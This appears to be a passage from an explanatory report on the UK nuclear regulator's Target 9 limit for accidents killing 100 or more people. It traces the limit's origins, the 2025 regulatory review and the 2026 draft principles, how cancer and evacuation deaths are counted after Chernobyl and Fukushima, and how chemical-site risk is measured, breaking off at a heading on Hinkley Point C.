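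P44 was difficult to apply because the relationship between the size of a release and the number of deaths was uncertain, and because at some sites the main danger came from other substances. Research did not solve these problems. For the 2006 edition, the inspectorate considered counting deaths, measuring how far the emergency planning area around a site would have to expand, or combining the two. It commissioned the Health Protection Agency to study how the results would vary between British sites. It then chose to count deaths, because it could not find adequate technical support for a target based on emergency measures and because a count of deaths resembled the HSE point. ONR kept the target in 2014, when it revised the principles after the Fukushima accident.

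| Source | Accident | Frequency | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's nuclear document, 1988 | "considerable accident" | 1 in 10,000 years | a national programme of reactors |
| Barnes report, 1990 | 100 to several hundred deaths | 1 in 100,000 years | the proposed Hinkley Point C |
| HSE's nuclear document, 1992 | large release | 1 in 10 million years (objective) | one reactor |
| Assessment principles, 2006 and 2014 | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 years (BSL) and 1 in 10 million years (BSO) | one site |

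ONR attributes the figure of 1 in 100,000 to HSE's nuclear document as well as to Barnes. But where HSE discusses levels of societal risk in the 1992 edition, it calls for a limit at each plant without giving a number. The 1 in 100,000 that it credits to Barnes in the same chapter is a limit on the risk to an individual member of the public.

The BSL can also be derived from the risk at Canvey Island. In 1992 HSE estimated that a programme of 20 to 50 modern reactors would have about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the plants at Canvey. Dividing Canvey's frequency of 1 in 5,000 equally among 20 reactors gives 1 in 100,000 for each, and dividing it among 50 gives 1 in 250,000. HSE did not present this as the origin of the BSL, and its estimate of reactor risk had changed since 1988, when it put the risk from 20 reactors at about a tenth of Canvey's, using calculations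 that took little account of human error.

### Why the limit is stricter than the HSE point

A line of slope −1 through the HSE point allows accidents with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years. The BSL in Target 9 is ten times stricter. The BSO is also ten times stricter than the lower line that HSE used for chemical sites, which was 1 in a million per year for 100 deaths. A slope of −2 through the HSE point would explain only a little of the gap between that point and the BSL, because it would put the limit for 100 deaths at once in 20,000 years. The slope would have to be about −4.3 to reach the BSL.

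The comparison changes for larger accidents, because Target 9 has no separate limit for them:

| Deaths (N) | Line of slope −1 through the HSE point | Highest frequency within the Target 9 BSL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

A nuclear site whose only serious accident would kill 10,000 people once in 200,000 years would meet the BSL, but its risk would be five times what the line allows. Target 9 is therefore the stricter test only for accidents with fewer than 1,000 deaths. HSE believes that much larger nuclear accidents are far less likely, which makes this gap less worrying, but the target doesn't set a lower limit for them.

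In 1992 HSE gave several reasons for holding nuclear power to a stricter standard than Canvey. One was that society can choose whether to build reactors. That reason cannot explain why Target 9 is stricter than the HSE point, because HSE also intended that point for hazards that society has some choice about accepting.

HSE also argued that any reactor in a programme could cause the accident, so their combined risk is what matters to the public. Ten sites with risks at the BSL would together have an accident of this size about once in 10,000 years, which was the national limit HSE proposed in 1988. But Britain also has many hazardous chemical sites, so if the number of sites justifies a stricter limit for each nuclear site, it also justifies one for each chemical site.

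A stronger reason is that a large nuclear accident could make land and buildings unusable for a long time. An explosion at a fuel depot usually would not, so it is reasonable to want a nuclear accident with the same number of deaths to be rarer. It is less clear that it should be ten times rarer, and ONR's explanation of the target does not estimate this other harm. The number of deaths is also an imperfect measure of that harm, because a release that forced a whole town to move but killed 60 people would not count towards Target 9.

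People may also fear death from radiation more than other kinds of death. HSE raised this possibility but pointed out that most victims would die of cancer many years later. It estimated that such a death typically shortens life by about 15 years, compared with 35 for a death in an ordinary accident. By that measure, 100 late deaths are equivalent to about 43 immediate ones. The line through the HSE point allows a frequency of about 1 in 4,300 for 43 deaths, so the BSL would be about 23 times stricter than the line.

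The best explanation for the target's value is that new reactors can meet it. By 1992 HSE put the chance of a large release from a modern station at significantly less than 1 in 100,000 per year. HSE openly reasoned this way about individual risk. Barnes had proposed that the risk to any member of the public should be at most 1 in 100,000 per year, and HSE interpreted this as his condition for approving one power station. It kept 1 in 10,000 per year as the limit for all industries and adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could broadly achieve it.

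The inspectorate handled his figure for societal risk differently, by making it the BSL. If it had again set the limit ten times above his figure, the BSL would be 1 in 10,000 per year, on the line through the HSE point. So the tenfold difference between nuclear and chemical sites may come from how officials used two findings of the same inquiry, rather than from a judgement that nuclear accidents are ten times worse. In practice the difference is smaller for old sites, because ONR uses the BSL as a benchmark for them, not an automatic requirement.

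### Several reactors on one site

Some of ONR's targets apply to each facility, but Target 9 covers every accident at the site. People downwind are exposed to the risk from all of the site's reactors. If each reactor had a separate allowance, the risk to the same town could grow with every reactor the operator added.

Suppose a site has two identical reactors, each with a frequency of 6 in a million per year for accidents causing 100 or more deaths. Either reactor alone would meet the BSL of 10 in a million, but their total of 12 in a million exceeds it. If the site had four identical reactors, each could have a frequency of at most 2.5 in a million, whereas on separate sites each could have 10 in a million. Target 9 is therefore harder to meet for a company that groups its reactors on one site, even though the national frequency of such accidents would be the same wherever it built them.

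Adding together the accident frequencies of separate reactors is not always right, because one event can damage several reactors. An earthquake that wrecks two of them is a single accident, so analysts should count its frequency once and add the deaths together. Studying each reactor separately can miss such accidents. If an accident at either of two small reactors could kill at most 60 people, neither reactor would count towards Target 9 on its own, but an earthquake that destroyed both could kill 120.

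The total also includes accidents at other buildings on the site, such as fuel stores. Target 9 applies to power stations, fuel factories, reprocessing plants, and sites that build or maintain nuclear submarines and weapons. Adjacent licensed sites each have their own allowance. ONR tells neighbouring sites to restrict their contributions to radiation doses in normal operation so that the total stays within the legal limit, but it has no such rule for Target 9.

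### What inspectors do with the result

ONR's policy is that a new facility should at least meet the BSL. An older site may exceed it because its designers worked to earlier standards or its equipment has deteriorated. Inspectors then assume that further improvements are very likely to be reasonably practicable, and press the operator to look for them, if necessary through new research. The site should continue to operate only if the operator can show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors also expect a plan to reduce the risk as soon as reasonably practicable, and consider whether to restrict the work or shut the site.

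Between the two figures, the operator must show that the risk is ALARP, and inspectors demand a stronger argument the closer the risk is to the BSL. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that, in practice, an operator at the BSL can refuse a safety measure only if it would cost ten times its benefit, and that this factor falls to one at the BSO.

If only deaths are counted, this rule justifies little spending for a nuclear power station. Suppose a site's serious accidents would kill 500 people on average and their total frequency is exactly at the BSL. The expected deaths are 0.005 per year. A measure that halved the frequency for 60 years would prevent 0.15 deaths, worth about £250,000 at HSE's 2008 value for preventing a death. With a factor of ten, the operator would have to spend up to about £2.5 million. The benefit could be much larger once the operator includes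 contaminated land and other effects on society, as ONR requires in an ALARP argument.

Below the BSO, inspectors need not ask for improvements and need only check that the operator's arguments are valid, but the operator's ALARP duty still applies.

Inspectors do not treat either figure as a precise boundary. ONR warns them not to get drawn into arguments about refining a calculation just to meet a target. Moving an estimate from just above the BSL to just below it doesn't make the site any safer. If a site only just meets a target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimate. Not every safety case needs a full calculation, and one purpose of Target 9 is to help inspectors decide whether a site needs more detailed analysis.

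### The 2025 review

In February 2025 the Prime Minister announced a taskforce to reform nuclear regulation so that projects would be faster and cheaper but no less safe. The taskforce, led by John Fingleton, published its final report that November, with 47 recommendations. Fingleton described Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and blamed regulation for part of the cost. He accepted that the industry had an excellent safety record, but complained that regulators and operators had become so cautious that they kept reducing risks even when the benefit was negligible.

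In one of the report's examples, the designers of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor added expensive air filters during the British assessment, which reduced doses by only one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

Fingleton criticised the BSOs in particular. ONR says they guide inspectors on where they can stop, but also that they reflect "modern safety standards and expectations". Fingleton argued that operators and regulators therefore treat them as objectives to meet, as the name implies. His main example is the BSO for the public's radiation dose in normal operation. ONR calculated it by treating a risk of one in a million per year as broadly acceptable and assuming that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to the risk of death. This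 gives 0.02 millisieverts per year, less than a hundredth of the 2.7 millisieverts that the average person in Britain receives, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

This criticism does not carry over easily to Target 9. People cannot compare a catastrophic accident with a natural background level, and Fingleton conceded that some of the targets reflect a high potential for harm and the public concern that goes with it. He wanted ONR to review all nine targets but did not call Target 9 too strict, and none of the case studies in his chapter on risk concerns it. But he also noted that international experts caution against adding up very low doses to predict a number of deaths, and this does affect Target 9.

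Three of the recommendations could change how Target 9 works, even if its figures stay the same:

- The government, and not the regulators, should define what risk is tolerable for the nuclear sector. Ministers should also direct ONR to accept that a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is ALARP, unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary.
- ONR should review its numerical targets to match the government's definition and international practice.
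- New regulations should replace the test of gross disproportion with one of proportion. The factors would include the number of people an accident might harm and whether a safety measure would prevent a desirable activity.

The last change could matter most for a site near the BSL. In the example above, the most an operator would have to spend on the measure might fall from £2.5 million to closer to £250,000, before counting land and other losses.

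### The 2026 draft and the expert panel

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), which carries ONR's account of the reforms. The review had set a June 2026 deadline for defining tolerable risk, and the government appointed an expert panel on the question.

On 27 July, before the panel had reported, ONR published draft principles for consultation. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), Target 9 becomes Risk Indicator 9. It still covers accidents at a site that cause 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual, and both figures are unchanged. ONR raised the lower figures for several radiation doses, for example from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts per year for members of the public in normal operation.

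The main change to Target 9 is to the meaning of the lower figure. The BSO becomes the regulatory focus level (RFL), and ONR states that RFLs "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document that the new name shows where it will direct its attention, and that operators may choose different measures for their own decisions.

| Calculated frequency per year | 2014 edition | July 2026 draft |
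|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors press for improvements and consider closing the site | The same, and ONR explicitly calls the risk unacceptable |
| Between the two figures | The operator must show that the risk is ALARP | The same |
| Below 1 in 10 million | Inspectors need not seek improvements | Inspectors should not seek improvements, provided that the estimate is credible |

The bottom row has changed from a permission to an instruction. An inspector who noticed a cheap improvement at a site below the BSO could ask for it under the 2014 edition, but should not under the draft. The operator's legal duty has not changed, so it would still have to make the improvement if it was reasonably practicable, but ONR would be less likely to point it out.

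Under a separate principle in the draft, operators should show that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence that could lead to a large or early release, by making it physically impossible or extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence. A large release here means one that would require off-site protective measures with no limit in time or area. Operators must support the claim with engineering arguments as well as calculated frequencies, so a low figure for Risk Indicator 9 would not be enough.

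The numbers in the draft may still change. ONR intends to update its risk framework when it receives the panel's findings, and is open to another revision after 2026. The consultation closed on 18 September. In its announcement, reprinted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026), ONR said it expected the final edition in December 2026.

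The government's part of the work was running late by the autumn. In mid-September, ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed or would change to speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Two weeks later, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The Centre also said that some clarifications on the definition of risk were more than 90 days overdue. As of early December 2026, neither the panel's findings nor the final edition of the principles appears to be public.

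### Reformers and critics

The reformers' best argument is that excessive caution does harm that a safety case leaves out. Fingleton estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and burning gas also damages people's health. If making a very small reduction in accident risk delays a reactor by a year, the delay could do more harm than the reduction prevents. Inspectors cannot weigh this when they assess a single plant. Fingleton therefore wants the government to take it into account when deciding what risk is tolerable, and R2P2 describes such matters as proper for government to consider.

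Critics dispute the comparison with gas. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, whose article is excerpted in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), argue that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They also accuse it of playing down safety risks and denying that the reforms involve trade-offs. They believe the government also has a less visible motive, which is to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. They say this industry receives more than £5 billion a year in value from the civil nuclear sector.

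The point about alternatives matters because whether a risk is tolerable depends on the benefit people get in return. If wind or solar power could provide the same benefit with less danger, there would be less reason to accept the risk of a nuclear accident. Fingleton's review did not address this because he took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. He presents nuclear power as a complement to renewable energy. If he is right, the fair comparison is between whole electricity systems, not between one reactor and a wind farm. The submarine argument is less relevant to Target 9, because it might explain why ministers want reform but does not show whether 1 in 100,000 is too strict or too lenient.

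People also disagree about who should decide how much risk the public bears. The reformers have a good case for elected ministers, since the present figures come from inspectors' interpretation of a planning inquiry in 1990. But the energy and defence departments, which want new reactors and submarines, would share responsibility for the definition. Fingleton reports that some people similarly worried that ONR would be less independent if it answered to a department that promotes nuclear technology. An expert panel could reduce the conflict of interest if it published its reasoning before ministers chose a number.

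The danger of the new instruction to inspectors depends on how wrong a calculated frequency could be. In 1992 HSE judged that human error and other factors that were hard to quantify should increase the probability of a large release by less than a factor of ten. If that holds, a site with a calculated frequency of 1 in 10 million would have a true frequency below 1 in a million, well within the BSL. Inspectors would overlook an unacceptable site only if the calculated frequency were too low by a factor of more than a hundred. An error that large is most likely where the analysts have missed an entire type of accident, and inspectors would find it only by examining the safety case, which the draft still allows them to do.

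## Which deaths count after a nuclear accident

Target 9 covers both immediate and "eventual" deaths, with a threshold of 100. The Chernobyl accident of 1986, the worst reactor accident in history, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within a few months, well below that threshold. But most estimates of the cancer deaths it caused lie between 4,000 and 60,000. Nobody can identify these victims individually, so analysts calculate the totals from radiation doses. The results depend on whose doses they include, how many years they cover, and what they assume about evacuation and food.

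### Early deaths and later cancers

A very high dose of radiation destroys tissue and can kill within weeks, for example by stopping the bone marrow from making blood cells. According to ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), a guide for inspectors, these effects begin at about 0.1 gray to the whole body, and doses of several gray are usually fatal. The gray measures the energy absorbed by each kilogram of tissue, and the sievert adjusts this for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of each organ. The two are equal for gamma rays that reach the whole body evenly. Doctors can usually tell that radiation caused such a death.

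*An Introduction to the Estimation of Risks* (Mobbs, Watson and colleagues, 2009) explains that the main effect of low radiation doses is a higher risk of cancer. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe, and the disease may take decades to appear. It usually looks the same as cancer from any other cause. The government expects mainly this sort of harm from a British accident. The Cabinet Office's *Civil nuclear accident* describes a planning scenario in which a release beyond the site boundary might cause cancers later but no immediate deaths off site.

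Whether a release kills early or late depends largely on how widely it spreads. If 100 people receive 10 sieverts each, nearly all will die within weeks. If the same total dose is spread over a million people, each receives 1 millisievert (mSv), a thousandth of a sievert. Nobody suffers radiation sickness, and the usual risk factor predicts about 50 cancer deaths.

The two kinds of death also add up differently. Jacobsen Analytics' *Research Report on Multi-Unit Level 3 PSA* (2019), commissioned by ONR, compared simulations of simultaneous releases from two reactors with the sum of two separate accidents. Adding the separate results gave a very good estimate of total deaths. But it underestimated early deaths in the one combination where each release could cause them by itself, because two doses that are each too small to kill can be lethal together. The estimate of the average number of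 early deaths was 17% too low, or 57% too low with evacuation and other countermeasures in the model.

### The linear no-threshold model

Scientists have measured the cancer risk from radiation mostly in people who received fairly large doses, especially the survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. To estimate the risk from small doses, regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, also assumes that a sievert received in small amounts does half the harm of a sievert received all at once.

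ONR uses a fatal cancer risk of 5% per sievert for the general public, so a dose of 1 mSv adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from cancer. ONR's guide for inspectors gives ICRP's figure of 5.5%, which includes an allowance for non-fatal cancers.

If the model is right, analysts do not need to know how a dose is shared out. Each person's extra risk is 0.05 times their dose in sieverts, so the expected number of deaths is 0.05 times the sum of everyone's doses. This sum is the collective dose, in person-sieverts. A hundred deaths therefore require

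100 / 0.05 = 2,000 person-sieverts

and many different accidents could produce that total:

| People exposed | Average dose | Extra risk of death for each person |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 mSv | 1 in 200 |
| 200,000 | 10 mSv | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 million | 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 |
| 69 million (the UK population) | 0.029 mSv | 1 in 690,000 |

The average person in Britain receives 0.029 mSv every four days from natural sources and medical procedures. An accident that gave everyone in the country four extra days' worth of radiation would reach the threshold of Target 9.

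No survey could confirm 100 extra cancer deaths among 2 million people. About 500,000 of those people will die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 600 in either direction.

The best direct evidence about low doses comes from nuclear workers. *INWORKS2*, a study of workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, found "reasonable evidence for a linear association" between cumulative dose and deaths from solid cancers. This supports the model at doses well below those of the bomb survivors. But the workers' doses averaged about 20 mSv over their careers, hundreds of times the smallest dose in the table, so applying the model to that smallest dose is still an extrapolation.

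The model has political opponents too. Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* blames it for rules that let regulators demand safety improvements however small the health benefit. President Trump's 2025 executive order on the US nuclear regulator included a call to abandon the model as the basis for controlling low doses. COMARE, which advises the British government on radiation and health, considered registering its concerns about the order but decided not to comment.

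For an accident that releases radioactive iodine from a reactor, ONR suggests that the slope, or risk per sievert, is one of the smaller uncertainties and could be wrong by a factor of about 3. The amount released could be wrong by a factor of 5 to 50, the calculation of how it spreads through the air by 10, and the estimate of how much enters food by 2 to 20. A threshold would make a much larger difference than a different slope, because it could reduce the calculated deaths from low doses to zero.

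### Where the count stops

Analysts estimate deaths in the last stage of a probabilistic safety analysis, known as Level 3. As ONR's *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024) describes it, this stage starts with the quantities of radioactive material released and ends with the effects on people and the environment. Somewhere the analysts have to stop counting. Suppose an accident gives these doses over the following century, after an evacuation of the area around the site:

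| Group | People | Average dose | Calculated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the site | 10,000 | 50 mSv | 25 |
| The surrounding region | 1 million | 1 mSv | 50 |
| Elsewhere in the UK | 30 million | 0.03 mSv | 45 |
| Neighbouring countries | 100 million | 0.02 mSv | 100 |

The total for the UK is 120, so the accident counts towards Target 9. Other rules and assumptions would give different answers:

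| Change | Calculated deaths | 100 or more? |
|---|---|---|
| Include neighbouring countries | 220 | Yes |
| Ignore anyone who receives less than 0.1 mSv | 75 | No |
| Count only people near the site | 25 | No |
| Stop after 50 years, if a fifth of the UK dose comes later | 96 | No |
| Assume food bans that avert a third of the UK dose | 80 | No |
| Assume no evacuation, if people near the site would then receive 150 mSv | 170 | Yes |

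ONR settles two of these choices in its 2014 principles. Analysts should count only deaths in the UK population, and add up doses over 100 years. ONR based both limits on studies by the Health Protection Agency. It sets no limit on distance within the UK, so a cancer death in Aberdeen caused by an accident in Somerset counts. Analysts need a weather model suited to such distances, and the one most often used in Britain is reliable only to a few tens of kilometres.

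The 100-year limit makes little difference for caesium-137, the main long-lived contaminant after a reactor accident, because half of it decays every 30 years and about nine-tenths is gone after a century. The limit leaves out far more of the dose from plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years. Analysts use wider boundaries for routine releases of radioactivity from nuclear sites. PHE (Public Health England, the Health Protection Agency's successor) calculated collective doses from these for Europe as well as the UK, over periods as long as 500 years.

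Counting only deaths in the UK is hard to defend on safety grounds. A release from the east coast could blow across the North Sea and cause cancers in the Netherlands that the operator does not have to count. The boundary makes the target easier to apply, and a British regulator answers to the British public, but neither point makes a foreign death less serious. The risk framework in ONR's July 2026 draft does not repeat the limits of 100 years and the UK population. ONR's 2024 guide had already warned inspectors that advice on periods and minimum doses was changing.

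ONR also requires analysts to count deaths on the site as well as off it. It excludes recovery work from its targets for individual workers once the plant is stable, but does not specify whether Target 9 covers people who come to clean up afterwards. At Chernobyl, more than half a million people did this work.

Analysts largely decide whether to account for evacuation, sheltering and food bans. ONR allows them to assume both short-term and long-term protective actions when they calculate societal risk, provided that the safety case justifies them. For the risk to individuals off site, they may assume only long-term actions, such as food bans and decontamination. ONR also warns against using protective actions as a way to get below a target.

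Analysts still have to guess what officials would do. *Public Health Protection in Radiation Emergencies* (Nisbet, 2019) sets out official advice for local authorities and others to adapt to the release, the place and the needs of the community. ONR thinks officials would probably evacuate people nearby if doses could reach 100 to 1,000 mSv, and might consider evacuating those very close to the site from 10 mSv. Assumptions about diet also matter because contaminated food may be the largest source of long-term dose. A reactor designer from Japan or France might treat fresh milk as insignificant, but in Britain it can be one of the main routes of exposure.

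Even after analysts make all these choices, each release has a range of possible death tolls because the weather varies. ONR describes two ways to count them. Analysts can count a release only for the weather conditions that lead to 100 deaths, so one that kills that many in 30% of conditions adds 30% of its frequency to the site's total. Or they can count the whole release if at least half of the possible outcomes exceed 100 deaths, and otherwise ignore it. Under that rule the same release would add nothing, while one that killed 100 people in 60% of conditions would add its full frequency.

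Counting only the worst weather can exaggerate small differences between accidents. ONR compares two accidents that would typically kill 60 and 70 people. They are almost equally bad, but one could exceed 100 deaths more than ten times as often as the other. ONR therefore tells inspectors not to overlook accidents just under the threshold, such as one that kills 99.

### Whether to count tiny doses

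The most disputed choice is the minimum dose. In its 2007 recommendations, ICRP advised against calculating cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses to large numbers of people. It regards collective dose as a tool for comparing safety measures, not for predicting deaths. An engineer can use it to choose between two filters because an error in the risk factor affects both options equally. In a prediction of deaths, the same error carries through to the result. A single total also does not show how much each person receives or when.

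ONR repeats this advice almost word for word in an annex to its 2014 principles. Yet in the main text it expects the deaths in Target 9 to come mainly from "very low doses to very large populations". The two passages are consistent only if "very low" means higher than "trivial", and ONR gives no figure for either. An analyst who left out doses below 0.1 mSv and one who counted every dose could both claim to follow the guidance. International bodies have become warier of collective dose in other settings too. According to *Independent dose assessment of General Nuclear System's UK HPR1000*, the International Atomic Energy Agency once offered a criterion of 1 person-sievert for a year's routine discharges but no longer offers any.

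Others argue that a cut-off leaves out real harm. In a 2006 report on Chernobyl, Ian Fairlie and David Sumner used collective dose to estimate deaths across the world. On the linear model, if a million people each run a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, ten deaths are expected, even though the risk to each person is trivial. A cut-off would also reward dilution, because a taller chimney could spread a release so thinly that every dose fell below the minimum. The calculated deaths would then fall to zero, although the collective dose had hardly changed.

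A cut-off can also make totals inconsistent. With a cut-off of 0.1 mSv, two releases that each gave the public 0.06 mSv would add no deaths to the total if they happened separately, but would if they happened together. Jacobsen Analytics warned that if regulators adopted a cut-off, adding up single-reactor results might underestimate deaths from accidents at several reactors.

There is little biological support for a cut-off based only on the dose from the accident. Everyone receives about 2.7 mSv a year from other sources. If there is a safe level of exposure above that, a small extra dose is harmless because the total remains safe. If there isn't, any extra dose adds to the risk, however small. Neither case depends on whether the dose from the accident exceeds 0.1 mSv.

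ICRP is right that nobody should present such a total as a forecast, but Target 9 does not require one. ONR suggests that inspectors can treat the target as a test of how well a design limits large releases. Collective dose is a reasonable measure of a release's size, so a cut-off is unnecessary for this purpose. The difficulty arises when someone compares 100 deaths calculated this way with 100 people killed by an explosion.

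### Chernobyl

In its 2008 report, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) confirmed radiation sickness in 134 plant and emergency workers at Chernobyl. Of these, 28 died within months. Two other workers died from the explosion and burns. Many children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. By 2005 there were more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children or teenagers, a large share of them due to the accident, but only 15 had died. A count of deaths therefore misses nearly all of the clearest harm to the public. A research report for ONR recommended considering a separate target for the thyroid, because the gland's sensitivity varies greatly with age and sex.

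UNSCEAR declined to predict the total number of cancer deaths because it considered the uncertainty at low doses unacceptable, but others have published estimates. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the three most affected countries, published one in 2005, and the World Health Organization (WHO) extended it in 2006. Also in 2006, Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues made an estimate for Europe, and Fairlie and Sumner made one for the world. In 2009 Alexey Yablokov and colleagues published a far higher figure.

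| Estimate | Population | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | About 600,000 of the most exposed workers, evacuees and residents | Doses and risk factors | Up to 4,000 |
| WHO | The same, plus several million people in other contaminated areas of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | Doses and risk factors | Up to 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | Europe, to 2065 | Doses and risk factors | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |
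| Fairlie and Sumner | The world | 600,000 person-sieverts, at 5% to 10% per sievert | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Yablokov and colleagues | The world, 1986 to 2004 | Death rates in more and less contaminated regions | 985,000 |

Apart from the last, these estimates differ mainly because they include different people. UNSCEAR put the average dose at about 120 mSv for 530,000 clean-up workers, and at 0.3 mSv for 500 million people in the rest of Europe. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, about 3,200 of the workers and about 7,500 people in the rest of Europe would die. Excluding doses below 1 mSv would remove most of the 7,500.

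Yablokov's total relies on comparing death rates between regions, which is a much weaker method. Death rates rose sharply across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s for reasons that included alcohol and poverty. A regional comparison cannot show that radiation caused the extra deaths unless it allows for such causes, and critics faulted the book for not doing so.

Chernobyl would count under Target 9 with almost any of the rules, if the Soviet Union is taken in place of the UK. The 6.4 million residents of contaminated areas received about 9 mSv each on average. That is some 58,000 person-sieverts, or 2,900 deaths, excluding clean-up workers and people in other countries. Target 9 would apply in the same way whether the true figure is 4,000 or 60,000, although a criterion line of slope −1 would require the larger accident to be 15 times rarer.

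### Fukushima and the deaths from evacuation

Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Nobody died of radiation sickness. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted for compensation purposes that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer, but this was not scientific proof. UNSCEAR found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, and does not expect any future increase in cancer to be detectable.

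An increase in deaths too small to detect can still amount to more than 100 calculated deaths. In 2013 UNSCEAR estimated that the Fukushima accident would give the population of Japan a lifetime collective dose of about 48,000 person-sieverts, an average of less than 0.4 mSv per person. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that gives 2,400 deaths. Published estimates of the deaths are lower. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson (2012) calculated 130 worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100, and Jan Beyea and colleagues (2013) calculated about 1,000.

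The Fukushima accident would probably count under the rules for Target 9. Fukushima Prefecture alone, with about 2 million people, would reach 100 deaths at an average dose of 1 mSv. UNSCEAR's 2013 dose estimates for adults in districts that were not evacuated ranged from 1 to about 4 mSv in the first year alone, though it later lowered some of them.

The evacuation did more visible harm. About 160,000 people left their homes. Dozens of hospital patients and care home residents died during the move or soon after, and others died later from interrupted treatment, stress or suicide. By 2014 Japanese authorities had linked 1,793 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and displacement, and the total has since passed 2,300. Local panels decide which deaths qualify, and some of these people might have died because of the earthquake and tsunami even without a nuclear accident.

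If the evacuation caused all of these deaths, it killed about 1 in 70 evacuees. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, a dose of about 290 mSv carries the same risk. UNSCEAR estimated that evacuation spared adults up to about 50 mSv. Even if it had spared all 160,000 people that much, it would have prevented about 400 cancer deaths. On these figures, the evacuation caused several times as many deaths as it prevented. A shorter or better organised evacuation would have killed fewer people, but officials could not know in March 2011 that the releases would not get worse.

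Target 9 does not clearly include deaths of this kind. ONR's 2014 wording covers deaths "from accidents at the site resulting in exposure to ionising radiation". Read literally, that could include an evacuee who died on a bus, although ONR's explanation discusses only radiation. ONR's 2026 draft refers to deaths "due to exposure to ionising radiation", which excludes such a death.

One argument for leaving out evacuation deaths is that the operator designs the reactor but does not decide who has to leave, and the death toll of an evacuation depends on hospitals, transport and housing. Including these deaths could make a well-designed plant look bad because the local council had a poor emergency plan. Regulation also already takes some account of them, because ONR requires operators to consider all effects on society directly attributable to an accident when they argue that risk is ALARP.

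The case fails when the calculation subtracts the cancer deaths that evacuation prevents. Suppose an accident would cause 150 cancer deaths if nobody moved. Evacuating 100,000 people spares them an average of 20 mSv each and prevents 100 of those deaths, so the calculated total falls to 50. If 1 in 500 evacuees dies because of the move, a seventh of the Fukushima rate, the evacuation kills 200 people. The actual toll rises from 150 to 250, but the accident no longer counts towards Target 9. Assuming an even larger evacuation would reduce the calculated total further.

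A consistent calculation would either account for both the deaths that evacuation prevents and those it causes, or leave evacuation out. Leaving it out is simpler and would keep the target focused on the plant, but it would overstate deaths wherever people would leave in time, so analysts would need to present the more realistic figure alongside it.

### How chemical sites count harm

Analysts of chemical accidents mostly count the people whom a fire, explosion or toxic cloud would kill at the time or soon afterwards. They do not normally add up small exposures across the country to predict cancers over the next century. The difference is partly practical, because no equivalent of the sievert covers thousands of industrial chemicals.

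HSE bases its advice on building near chemical sites on a "dangerous dose" rather than on deaths. This dose would cause severe distress to almost everyone exposed, send many to hospital, seriously injure some and kill the most vulnerable. It would kill between 1% and 5% of a typical population. HSE also defines a higher level of harm that would kill about half.

The dose of a toxic gas depends on its concentration and the length of exposure. For chlorine, HSE squares the concentration in parts per million and multiplies it by the minutes of exposure. A dangerous dose is 108,000, which is equivalent to breathing about 104 parts per million for ten minutes. The dose that kills half the people exposed is 484,000, or about 220 parts per million for the same time. Someone exposed to half the dangerous concentration does not count as even a fraction of a casualty.

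This makes the figures for nuclear and chemical sites hard to compare. If 1,000 people received exactly a dangerous dose of chlorine, between 10 and 50 would be likely to die. The number of people exposed to that level would be 1,000, and the number of deaths perhaps 30. Neither figure would include anyone who died years later from damaged lungs. Under Target 9, by contrast, an accident can reach 100 deaths without making anyone ill in the first year.

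The tenfold gap between the nuclear BSL and the line through the HSE point therefore understates how much more strictly Britain treats nuclear accidents. If nuclear analysts counted only prompt deaths, as chemical analysts usually do, neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima would reach 100 deaths. Some chemical accidents now counted as killing fewer than 50 people might pass that number if analysts included delayed deaths from low exposures, although for many substances nobody has the data to calculate these.

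## Testing the Hinkley Point C reactor design against the target

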